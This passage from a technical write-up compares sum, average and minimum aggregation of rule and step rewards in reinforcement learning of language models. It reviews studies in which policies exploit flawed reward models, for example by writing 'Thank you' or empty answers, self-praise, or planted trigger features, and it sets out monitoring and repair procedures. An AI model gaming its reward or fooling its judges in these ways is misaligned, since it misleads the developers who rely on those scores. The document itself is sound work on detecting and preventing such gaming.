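Even strong correlation leaves some disagreement, but 8% of pairs may be too few to change a policy noticeably. Yuan and colleagues provide some support for this. In open-ended chat, where their three rewards mostly rose together, they tested a method that gives more weight to whichever dimension scores lowest. Qwen3-4B scored 78.7 overall with this method and 78.9 with equal weights. Correctness, the lowest-scoring dimension, didn't improve either (77.0 compared with 77.2). On mathematics problems, where the rewards competed, changing the weights made a large difference.

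Model size may also matter. GPT-2-medium has roughly 350 million parameters, and a model that weak can probably improve on most principles at once, with little trade-off between them. A larger policy that already does well on the easy principles might behave differently.

Training may also have been too short or too gentle for the aggregations to produce different results. The paper doesn't report how far the policies moved from their starting point. They moved far enough to beat the single-model policy easily, so too little training can't be the whole explanation. But overoptimization appears late, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so runs that stop early can look alike even if they would have diverged later.

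The overall win rate is a more serious problem, because it can hide a large difference on one rule. Suppose a policy trained on the average breaks the urgent-care rule in 5% of its responses, and one trained on the minimum breaks it in 1%. If the two are otherwise equally good and the judge notices every violation, the second policy wins only 52% of comparisons. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 4,900 comparisons, whereas counting violations directly would take about 280 responses from each policy.

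In MORLAIF, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight in the fitted sum, because the responses people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. The weighted sum therefore rewarded sycophancy, while the minimum discouraged it whenever the sycophancy rule had the lowest score. The two policies could have differed in sycophancy and still won equally often in overall judgments.

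The scores may also not have been comparable across principles, because preference models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary constant in their scores and Williams describes no step that removes it. If one principle had a low constant, its score could have been the minimum for nearly every response, and the "minimum" run would in effect have trained on that principle alone.

Williams reports no scores on individual principles for the trained policies, and he had no second judge for each principle, so his experiment can't show whether any policy exploited its toxicity or factuality model. It shows only that the choice of aggregation made no visible difference to one small policy's overall win rate.

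### The sum and the minimum over reasoning steps

Cheng and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2025, but they combined scores for the steps of a mathematical solution, not for different rules. A *process reward model* scores each step for correctness. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, credits the step with the lowest score instead.

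To do this, PURE multiplies each step's score by its softmin weight before adding up the rewards. At a temperature near zero, only the worst step keeps its score and every other step gets zero. The worst step and all steps before it then receive the worst score as their credit, while later steps receive none. For a solution with step scores of 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5, the credit before subtracting a baseline is:

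| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At *T* = 0.1, the temperature the researchers used, the credit is almost the same as at *T* = 0. The sum strongly rewards the opening steps of a failed solution. In the researchers' runs, opening steps that discussed the problem tended to score higher than steps that tried to solve it, so the policy learned to discuss the problem without ever solving it.

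The researchers trained a process reward model on human labels for individual steps, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. With sum aggregation, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. With minimum aggregation, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on the same benchmarks, using the best saved checkpoint of each trained model.

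| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct final answer only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

With the minimum, step scores worked about as well as checking final answers, and on one benchmark they reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the training steps. The advantage of the 53.3 in the last row comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with the answer checks and 60% without them. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the two versions differ by less than a point.

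The minimum delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. At training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every experiment that used step scores alone. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these responses high scores because it processes a solution from left to right and can't detect that nothing will follow. An empty solution has no wrong step to lower the minimum.

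Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse. But in a run with doubled step rewards, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### An earlier result in the other direction

In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) had also trained a policy, OPT-1.3B, on combined step scores. A process reward model with 300 million parameters scored the steps, and PPO used the average, product, maximum or minimum of those scores as one reward for the whole solution.

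The maximum did best on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, and the product also helped. The average and the minimum both made the policy worse. On MATH, a harder set, all four made the policy worse than it was before reinforcement learning, while a reward model that judged the whole solution improved it.

The trial run is weak evidence against the minimum. The researchers used different batch sizes, from 126 for the product to 160 for the maximum, and they halved the learning rate of PPO's value network for the maximum and the minimum. They also clipped rewards at 0.7, which affects the maximum more than the minimum. The policies were also poor at mathematics. In extra runs with the product and only one of the two problem sets, accuracy was below 3% on both benchmarks, so a few problems could change the ranking.

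The pattern is also hard to explain by how each function treats the weakest step. For scores between 0 and 1, the product is never higher than the minimum, and both are low if any step scores badly, yet the product helped and the minimum hurt. The differences in training settings may explain this better than the aggregations.

### Why steps are weaker evidence than rules

Each of the two studies of reasoning steps took the minimum over scores from a single process reward model. That model's scores for different steps share a scale, so these experiments avoid the offsets that can make one rule's model set the minimum too often. They also have no weakest rule model. A policy that learns to exploit the process reward model can use the same trick at every step, whereas a trick that inflates the urgent-care score may not affect the plain-language score.

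The policy also controls how many steps it writes. Under a sum, it can get a higher reward by adding steps that score well, and under the minimum, it can reduce the risk of a low score by writing fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues saw policies put a whole solution into one very long step when they used a baseline that penalized extra steps. With rules, however, a developer fixes the number in advance, which makes the sum of their scores equivalent to the average. The training collapse under the sum in PURE therefore doesn't imply that training on averaged rule scores would collapse.

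PURE also changes which parts of a response get credit. Part of its success probably comes from no longer rewarding the good opening of a bad solution. A minimum over rules can't do that, because when rule scores are combined into one reward, every token in the response gets the same advantage under either aggregation.

Finally, a single wrong step usually ruins a mathematical solution, so the minimum matches the task. Many rules aren't like that.

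### Recent comparisons with different rewards

Li and colleagues come closer because they combine two different rewards. In their experiments with Qwen models, they combined a reward for correctness with a flawed reward for negative answers. Taking the minimum of the two usually failed, as did taking the average. They repeated the test with two Llama models. The table shows the percentage of problems that each policy solved in at least one of four attempts, and the percentage of its final answers that were negative.

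| Training reward | Solved, Llama-3.2-3B | Negative answers, Llama-3.2-3B | Solved, Llama-3.1-8B | Negative answers, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.1 | 6.9 | 87.3 | 6.5 |
| Correctness only | 93.9 | 7.2 | 92.6 | 7.5 |
| Average of the two | 8.1 | 99.0 | 7.5 | 99.9 |
| Minimum of the two | 8.3 | 94.8 | 23.5 | 82.4 |

The minimum gives no reward for a correct positive answer, so the policy loses nothing on most problems by giving a negative answer, and it gains reward on the few problems with a negative solution. Across the two Qwen and two Llama models, training with the minimum led to at least as many solved problems as training with the average, but it avoided collapse only with Qwen3-1.7B.

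This experiment tracks how far the policy pursues the flawed reward and checks correctness on new problems. But both rewards are exact yes-or-no checks written as programs, so the experiment can't show what happens when a learned rule model makes mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

Other recent comparisons also don't measure, rule by rule, how much a policy exploits learned rule models under the minimum and under the average. Huang and colleagues tested a Min-Score baseline and found that it lowered general benchmark scores compared with equal weights. In ProRubric, one judge gave each grouping a single verdict. Fan and colleagues ran each of their methods three times with identical settings, which is a good example for a trial, but they studied how to transform scores before averaging them.

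### Setting up a trial

No one has yet run the trial below, which is designed to fill this gap. It uses the health assistant with five rules, each scored by its own calibrated model.

Before training, the developer should score a sample of the starting policy's responses and count how often the average and the minimum rank two responses to the same prompt differently. If they disagree on only a few percent of pairs, the training runs will probably look alike, and the developer needs harder prompts or less closely related rules. The developer should also count how often each rule has the lowest score and so sets the minimum.

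The trial compares four aggregations:

- the average
- the log-sum-exp soft minimum at *T* = 0.3
- the log-sum-exp soft minimum at *T* = 0.1
- the minimum

The runs differ only in the aggregation. They use the same starting policy, prompts, number of responses per prompt, learning rate and KL penalty. If one aggregation needs a different learning rate to train well, every aggregation should get the same number of tuning runs.

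The developer runs each aggregation with two versions of the urgent-care model, one as accurate as possible and one trained on far fewer labels. The urgent-care rule should bind often, since the minimum is supposed to be dangerous for rules that do. The developer needs to calibrate the weakened model separately. Otherwise a change in its offset could make the rule bind more or less often, and the trial would mix up the effects of the offset with those of lower accuracy.

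A developer could instead plant a known flaw, such as extra credit for a stock phrase. The developer could then easily count how often the policy uses the phrase, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than the errors of a real rule model. Errors from training a rule model on fewer labels are more natural, but the developer doesn't know them in advance.

A smaller control tests the opposite prediction. The developer weakens the model for a rule that rarely has the lowest score, perhaps tone, and trains only with the average and the minimum. The average rewards the policy for fooling this model, but the minimum should provide little reward for it.

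### How many runs

Results from single runs can be badly misleading, as an accidental test by Li and colleagues shows. When both rewards are yes or no, one of their aggregations, a smooth version of "both rewards must be satisfied", is equivalent to the average, because GRPO gives each response the same advantage under either one. Yet when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to be correct and brief, accuracy stayed between 55% and 62% in the run with the average and collapsed to between 26% and 29% in the other. If the two aggregations had not been equivalent, the gap would have looked like strong evidence for the average.

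Repeating the run with different random seeds measures this variation. Suppose runs with the same settings differ by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in how often they break a rule. With three seeds per aggregation, two aggregations must differ by about 4.5 points for an ordinary significance test to detect the difference. With five seeds, 2.9 points is enough. Scoring more responses from each policy doesn't reduce the variation between seeds, because it only measures the same few policies more precisely.

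Testing four aggregations with two versions of the urgent-care model and five seeds takes 40 runs, and the tone control adds 10. Each run scores 512 responses per step on five rules for 300 steps, which comes to 768,000 rule scores per run and about 38 million in total. A developer without the compute for this can start with six runs, using the average and the minimum, the weakened urgent-care model and three seeds. Those runs would reveal a large effect but couldn't rule out a moderate one.

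### What to measure

Each rule needs its own held-out judge, which is given only that rule. The judge should use a different underlying model from the rule model, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. The developer should have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, especially where the judge disagrees with the rule model.

The main measure of exploitation is the number of *false passes*, responses that reach the rule model's pass mark but break the rule according to the held-out judge. Suppose that before training, the urgent-care model passes 50 of 100 responses and the judge rejects 4 of those. After training, the model passes 95 and the judge rejects 30. If we ignore good responses that the rule model rejects, real compliance has risen from 46 to 65. That is a rise of 19 points, while the rule model's pass rate has risen by 45, so more than half of the apparent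 improvement is false. Both false passes and compliance need to be reported to show the exploitation and the real progress.

For each rule, the test set should include about 300 prompts on which a violation is possible. If one health question in 20 involves an emergency, 1,000 ordinary health questions contain only about 50 that can test a rule about emergencies. The developer should also record response length, refusals and the judge's score for answering the question, because a policy can reduce its violations by saying less.

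### Comparing at equal distance

After the same number of steps, one policy may have moved much further from its starting point than another, so any difference between them could come from the amount of optimization rather than the aggregation. The developer should save checkpoints throughout training, measure each one's KL divergence from the starting policy on text the trained policy generated, and compare checkpoints with similar KL divergences.

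If response lengths differ, policies can rank differently by KL divergence per token than by KL divergence per response. In the short single-reward runs by Li and colleagues with Qwen3-1.7B, the policy trained for brevity had a divergence of 3.47 per token, and the one trained for correctness had 0.29. If their responses were about 9 and 330 tokens long, as in the full runs, the divergences per response were about 31 and 96. On that assumption, the brevity policy had moved 12 times as far as the correctness policy per token but only a third as far per response. The trial should report both measures, and a conclusion that holds for only one of them is not reliable.

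Training also has to continue long enough for exploitation to appear. Cheng and colleagues saw more than 200 stable steps before it appeared under the minimum, so a trial that ended at step 200 would have made the minimum look safe. Reporting only the best checkpoint also hides late exploitation. A sensible rule is to train until the held-out scores fall in at least one aggregation's runs, then train all the others for the same number of steps.

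### Reading the results

The developer should write down before the trial which results would count for each expectation. All of these comparisons are at equal distance from the starting policy:

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| With the accurate model, the minimum leads to fewer urgent-care violations than the average | The minimum prevents compensation |
| With the weakened model, the minimum leads to more false passes than the average, and the gap is much smaller with the accurate model | The minimum steers the policy toward errors in the weakest rule model |
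| With the weakened model, false passes rise equally under both | The flaw matters more than the aggregation |
| With the weakened tone model, the average leads to more false passes than the minimum | The minimum protects against errors in rules that rarely bind |
| The minimum leads to fewer violations, but responses are shorter and answer fewer questions | The policy has learned to say less |
| The results are close, and the range of uncertainty excludes any difference that would matter | The choice of aggregation matters little for these rules |

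The first two results can both occur. The minimum may prevent compensation when the rule models are accurate and encourage exploitation when one is weak. A developer who has to use a weak model would then decide by the total number of urgent-care violations in the runs with that model. The minimum could produce more false passes and still leave fewer violations overall.

The two soft minimums help separate a real effect from noise. If the minimum causes more exploitation than the average, exploitation should usually increase from the average to *T* = 0.3, then to *T* = 0.1, and then to the minimum. A result that rises and falls as the temperature decreases is more likely to come from variation between runs, although an intermediate temperature could be best for overall compliance.

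If the average and the minimum give clearly different results, the developer should test both again with a policy of a different size or family. The outcome can depend on the model, as it did for the minimum in the negative-answer experiment.

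## Detecting and repairing exploitation during training

A trial helps a developer choose an aggregation method, but exploitation can still begin in the full training run. The developer can't detect it from the reward curve, because fooling a rule model raises the reward just as real improvement does. Under minimum aggregation, a fooled rule model also stops setting the reward once its score is no longer the lowest, so the developer has to monitor every rule separately.

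### What to record

No one has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each part is simple.

1. For every training response, log all the rule scores and which rule was lowest. Training already computes these scores, so this costs almost nothing. A rule's *binding share* is the percentage of responses on which it is the binding rule.

2. Every 25 steps or so, have the current policy answer a fixed set of prompts, with about 300 for each rule, as in the trial. The rule model and that rule's held-out judge both score these responses.

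3. For each rule, subtract the held-out score from the rule score and plot this gap over time, along with the number of false passes.

4. Take the prompts on which a rule was binding at the previous checkpoint, and sort them by how much its score has risen since. People then read the old and new responses with the largest rises side by side, without seeing the scores. They say whether the new response complies better and note any feature that keeps recurring.

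5. Pause training if a rule's gap has widened at two checkpoints in a row, its held-out score hasn't risen, and the readers have found a recurring trick.

Readers start with the binding rules because inflating those scores raises the reward most. They should also see some of the highest-scoring responses overall. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces overoptimization to reward errors at the top of the range, where the reward doesn't reliably separate excellent responses from very good ones.

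Held-out judges add a moderate cost. In a 300-step run with five rules and 13 checkpoints, they give 19,500 verdicts, compared with 768,000 training scores. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used an evaluation judge that cost 20 times as much as its training judge. At that ratio, monitoring would raise the cost of scoring by about half.

People have to read responses because a policy can fool a held-out judge too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, describes policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policies' outputs also fooled the stronger judge used to check them, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

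### Three patterns in the log

The table shows one rule from each of three invented training runs. The rule model and the held-out judge use the same calibrated scale.

| Run | Step | Rule score | Held-out score | Gap | Binding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 70% |
| Exploitation | 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 40% |
| Exploitation | 200 | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 10% |
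| Honest improvement | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 70% |
| Honest improvement | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.02 | 40% |
| Honest improvement | 200 | 0.80 | 0.77 | +0.03 | 10% |
| Badly scaled rule | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 90% |
| Badly scaled rule | 100 | 0.43 | 0.83 | −0.40 | 90% |
| Badly scaled rule | 200 | 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.40 | 90% |

Without the held-out score, exploitation and real improvement look identical. In both runs the rule score doubles and the rule stops binding, which a developer might take as a sign that the policy has learned to follow the rule.

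The badly scaled rule has a large gap from the beginning that doesn't change. Its model scores every response 0.4 too low, so its score keeps setting the reward even though the policy mostly complies with the rule. This rule needs calibration rather than a repair for exploitation.

Changes in the gap are therefore more informative than its size. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in a judge shifts its whole curve up or down, but can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. A held-out score that rises more slowly than the rule score is harder to interpret. If the held-out judge's scores for compliant and violating responses are only half as far apart as the rule model's, a real improvement that raises the rule score from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the held-out score from 0.4 to 0.6. The readers' verdicts are then needed to distinguish real improvement from exploitation.

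Comparing only the combined rewards would hide part of the error in a rule's score. Suppose that on one response the urgent-care model gives 0.8, its held-out judge gives 0.4, and the next-lowest rule has a correct score of 0.6. The minimum is 0.6 with the training score and 0.4 with the held-out score, so the combined reward is 0.2 too high even though the urgent-care score is 0.4 too high.

### How much new credit is undeserved

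Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation criterion by criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. The verdicts came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and from GPT-OSS-120B in the others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92%. The panel was not used to compute the training reward.

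Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. Counting only new credit leaves out most errors the judge was already making before training. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the estimate conservative.

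| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark not used in training, where the weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge policy was still improving at its last checkpoint. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates against the weak judge also rose by about 25 percentage points.

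The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36% of them, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a response that only matched the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

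### A signal from the policy itself

Panel verdicts are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each prompt. They then compute how likely the same policy is to write those responses with and without the rubric. For a response *y* to prompt *x*, the gap is

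[log π(*y*|*x*) − log π(*y*|*x*, rubric)] / number of tokens in *y*

The average over responses is normally negative. At −0.1, a typical token is about 10% less likely without the rubric. A value closer to zero means the policy behaves more as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run. It can therefore help a developer decide when to stop training, but it covers the whole rubric and doesn't identify the exploited rule. To find that rule, a developer could put one rule at a time in the instructions, though no one has tested this.

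### When the rubric leaves something out

Quality declined even with the strong judge. For the medical run, the panel compared answers from the trained and original policies. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

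Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mainly rewarded including things. Criteria for containing a fact, disclaimer or style feature carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or avoiding something carried less than 9%. The researchers acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. They also ran each setting only once, and the panel's unanimous rejections matched human experts' "fail" labels imperfectly, with an F1 score of about 80 out of 100.

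Taking the minimum can't solve this problem, because a missing rule has no score to include. The held-out judges for individual rules would also miss it, since each checks only its own rule. The monitoring should therefore include a judge that is given no rules and compares the current policy's answers with the original policy's.

### Locating the onset

Exploitation detectors are hard to test in ordinary training because nobody knows exactly when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting a known bias. Their environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and on instruction following, with one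 planted bias per run. The model exploited the bias in six of eight runs.

They locate the onset from two signals, the average difference between the reward with and without the planted bonus and the share of responses with rewards of at least 0.99 that contain the feature. They smooth both over five steps, then find the earliest step at which both meet their thresholds. They repeat this for every pairing of a difference threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) with a share threshold (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%), which gives 12 estimates. They take the most common estimate as the onset and use the earliest and latest as its range.

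The researchers then tested whether an agent could find when the exploitation began without seeing the two reward components. The agent had the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics from each step. It compared early and late responses, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often that shortcut appeared and narrowed down when it started.

| Planted bias | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
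| Medical, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The agent's estimates of when exploitation began fell within the range or at most six steps outside it. General coding agents given the same data also noticed exploitation, but their estimates were less accurate. A simpler monitor that examined three responses at each of 16 steps missed exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. Comparing responses across checkpoints therefore seems more useful than inspecting each checkpoint alone. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

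Exploitation began earlier for features that already tended to accompany good answers. In every run except the format run, the shortcut became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of when exploitation began. With checkpoints every 25 steps, a developer would have about four chances to notice in that time.

A general benchmark may not reveal the damage. The self-praise policy scored 23.7 on a specialized test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without the bias. On Arena-Hard, the self-praise policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, perhaps because the benchmark's judge also gives higher scores to self-praise.

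### Applying the measurements to a minimum

Neither study took a minimum over rules. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weighted sum, and CHERRL adds its bonus to one judge's overall score. Under a minimum, a scoring error can raise the reward only if it is in the model for the lowest-scoring rule, so undeserved credit should concentrate there. This prediction follows from how the minimum is calculated, but neither study measured it.

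The same measurements work under the minimum, because a developer can compute the exploitation rate without knowing how the scores are combined. But each rule needs its own rate. Suppose five equally weighted rules each gain 40 new passes, of which 10% are false for four rules and 70% for the binding one. The combined rate is 22%, about the same as the strong judge produced in science.

CHERRL's check for both a widening gap and a visible shortcut also works for a single rule, with the held-out judge replacing the clean reward. But the warning period may be shorter, because the next-lowest score limits how much a trick can raise the reward. The rule score may jump and then level off instead of climbing steadily.

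### Repairs, in order

The developer should first stop training and go back to the checkpoint where the exploited rule's held-out score was highest, provided the other held-out scores were acceptable there. Continuing usually makes things worse. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without countermeasures, the evaluation judge's score peaked at step 240 and was lower 360 steps later, although the training judge's score had kept rising. Going back also restores some variety to the responses, which GRPO needs. But the rule model still has the flaw, and the policy will probably learn to exploit it again.

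The next step is to retrain or replace the rule model. The best evidence for this repair is the seven-fold difference in undeserved credit between the two judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The developer should add labeled exploits to the training data, together with compliant responses that share the same surface feature. If every example containing "seek medical help" is a violation, the model may learn to punish the phrase, and the policy will stop giving the advice. The developer should keep some exploits out of the training data to test the new model, then recalibrate it. For a prompted judge, the equivalent repair is usually to switch to a stronger underlying model.

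If no single model is reliable enough, the developer can add an ensemble for that rule. It takes little effort to check first whether the candidate models reject the exploits already found. The weak and strong judges made a similar mix of errors, which suggests that different models may share blind spots.

Raising the soft-minimum temperature or capping the rule's weight comes later because neither corrects the rule model's error, and both again let high scores on other rules partly offset a low one. They make sense as temporary measures.

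Rewriting the rule comes last because it changes the standard, so the developer needs new labels and a new pass mark. But it should come first if the readers find that the responses comply with the rule as written and are still bad. The developer can split a rule with two requirements, such as sending the user to hospital and telling them not to drive, so that a judge can't pass a response that meets only one. The developer can also add a rule against the trick, as He and colleagues did when policies wrote self-evaluations to impress the judge. Under a minimum, such a rule can veto a response that uses the trick, but the model that scores it becomes another possible target.

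### Leaving out rules at random

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent exploitation with Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. It keeps at least three criteria and computes the usual weighted sum from the rest. All responses to the prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on steps that omit that criterion.

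They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on separate medical and science benchmarks. These are the stronger judge's average scores from step 400 to step 600:

| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
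| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly large, but those in medicine may be mostly chance. Almost every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated only one setting with ordinary dropout, the 4B medical policy at 50%, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. A variant that drops similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in all six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from that repeated setting, where the variant scored 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair of runs.

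Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. The 8B science policy without dropout peaked at 67.5, above the 57.4 that the best dropout run averaged later. Reverting to that peak would have helped more than dropout, but finding it requires the expensive judge.

Dropout is riskier with a minimum than with a weighted sum. Randomly dropping criteria from a weighted sum changes only the scale of each response's average advantage, before GRPO divides by the spread. With a minimum, it completely removes a rule's protection on the steps where that rule is dropped. Response A from the first example scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and its reward jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 whenever the urgent care rule is dropped. Hard requirements should therefore always count. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting them from dropout but didn't test it. A developer could instead keep the rule and vary which member of its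 ensemble scores each group, which is also untested.

### Deleting the rule, and what binds next

Deleting the exploited rule would end the exploitation, but it would also let the policy sacrifice that rule for higher scores on the others, which the minimum was meant to prevent. Without the urgent-care rule, the three responses in the first example have minimums of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and their advantages are +0.23, −0.07 and −0.17. GRPO now reinforces response A, which has the worst urgent-care advice, more strongly than it did under the average of all three rules, which still penalized the bad advice and gave A an advantage of +0.08. While the rule model is being repaired, it is safer to pause training or leave out the prompts where the rule matters, and to keep the held-out judge running.

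A successful repair can expose another weak model. In the earlier example, the five rules scored 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.4. Suppose the developer repairs the last rule's model and the policy genuinely improves to 0.8 on that rule. The fourth rule now sets the minimum at 0.75. Fooling its model previously left the minimum unchanged, but now raises it to 0.8, and the possible gain grows as the other scores improve. The absence of exploitation so far is weak evidence that this model is robust, because training gave little reward for exploiting it while another rule set the minimum.

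A sharp rise in a rule's binding share is therefore a reason to repeat the best-of-*n* search on that rule's model with the current policy before training continues.
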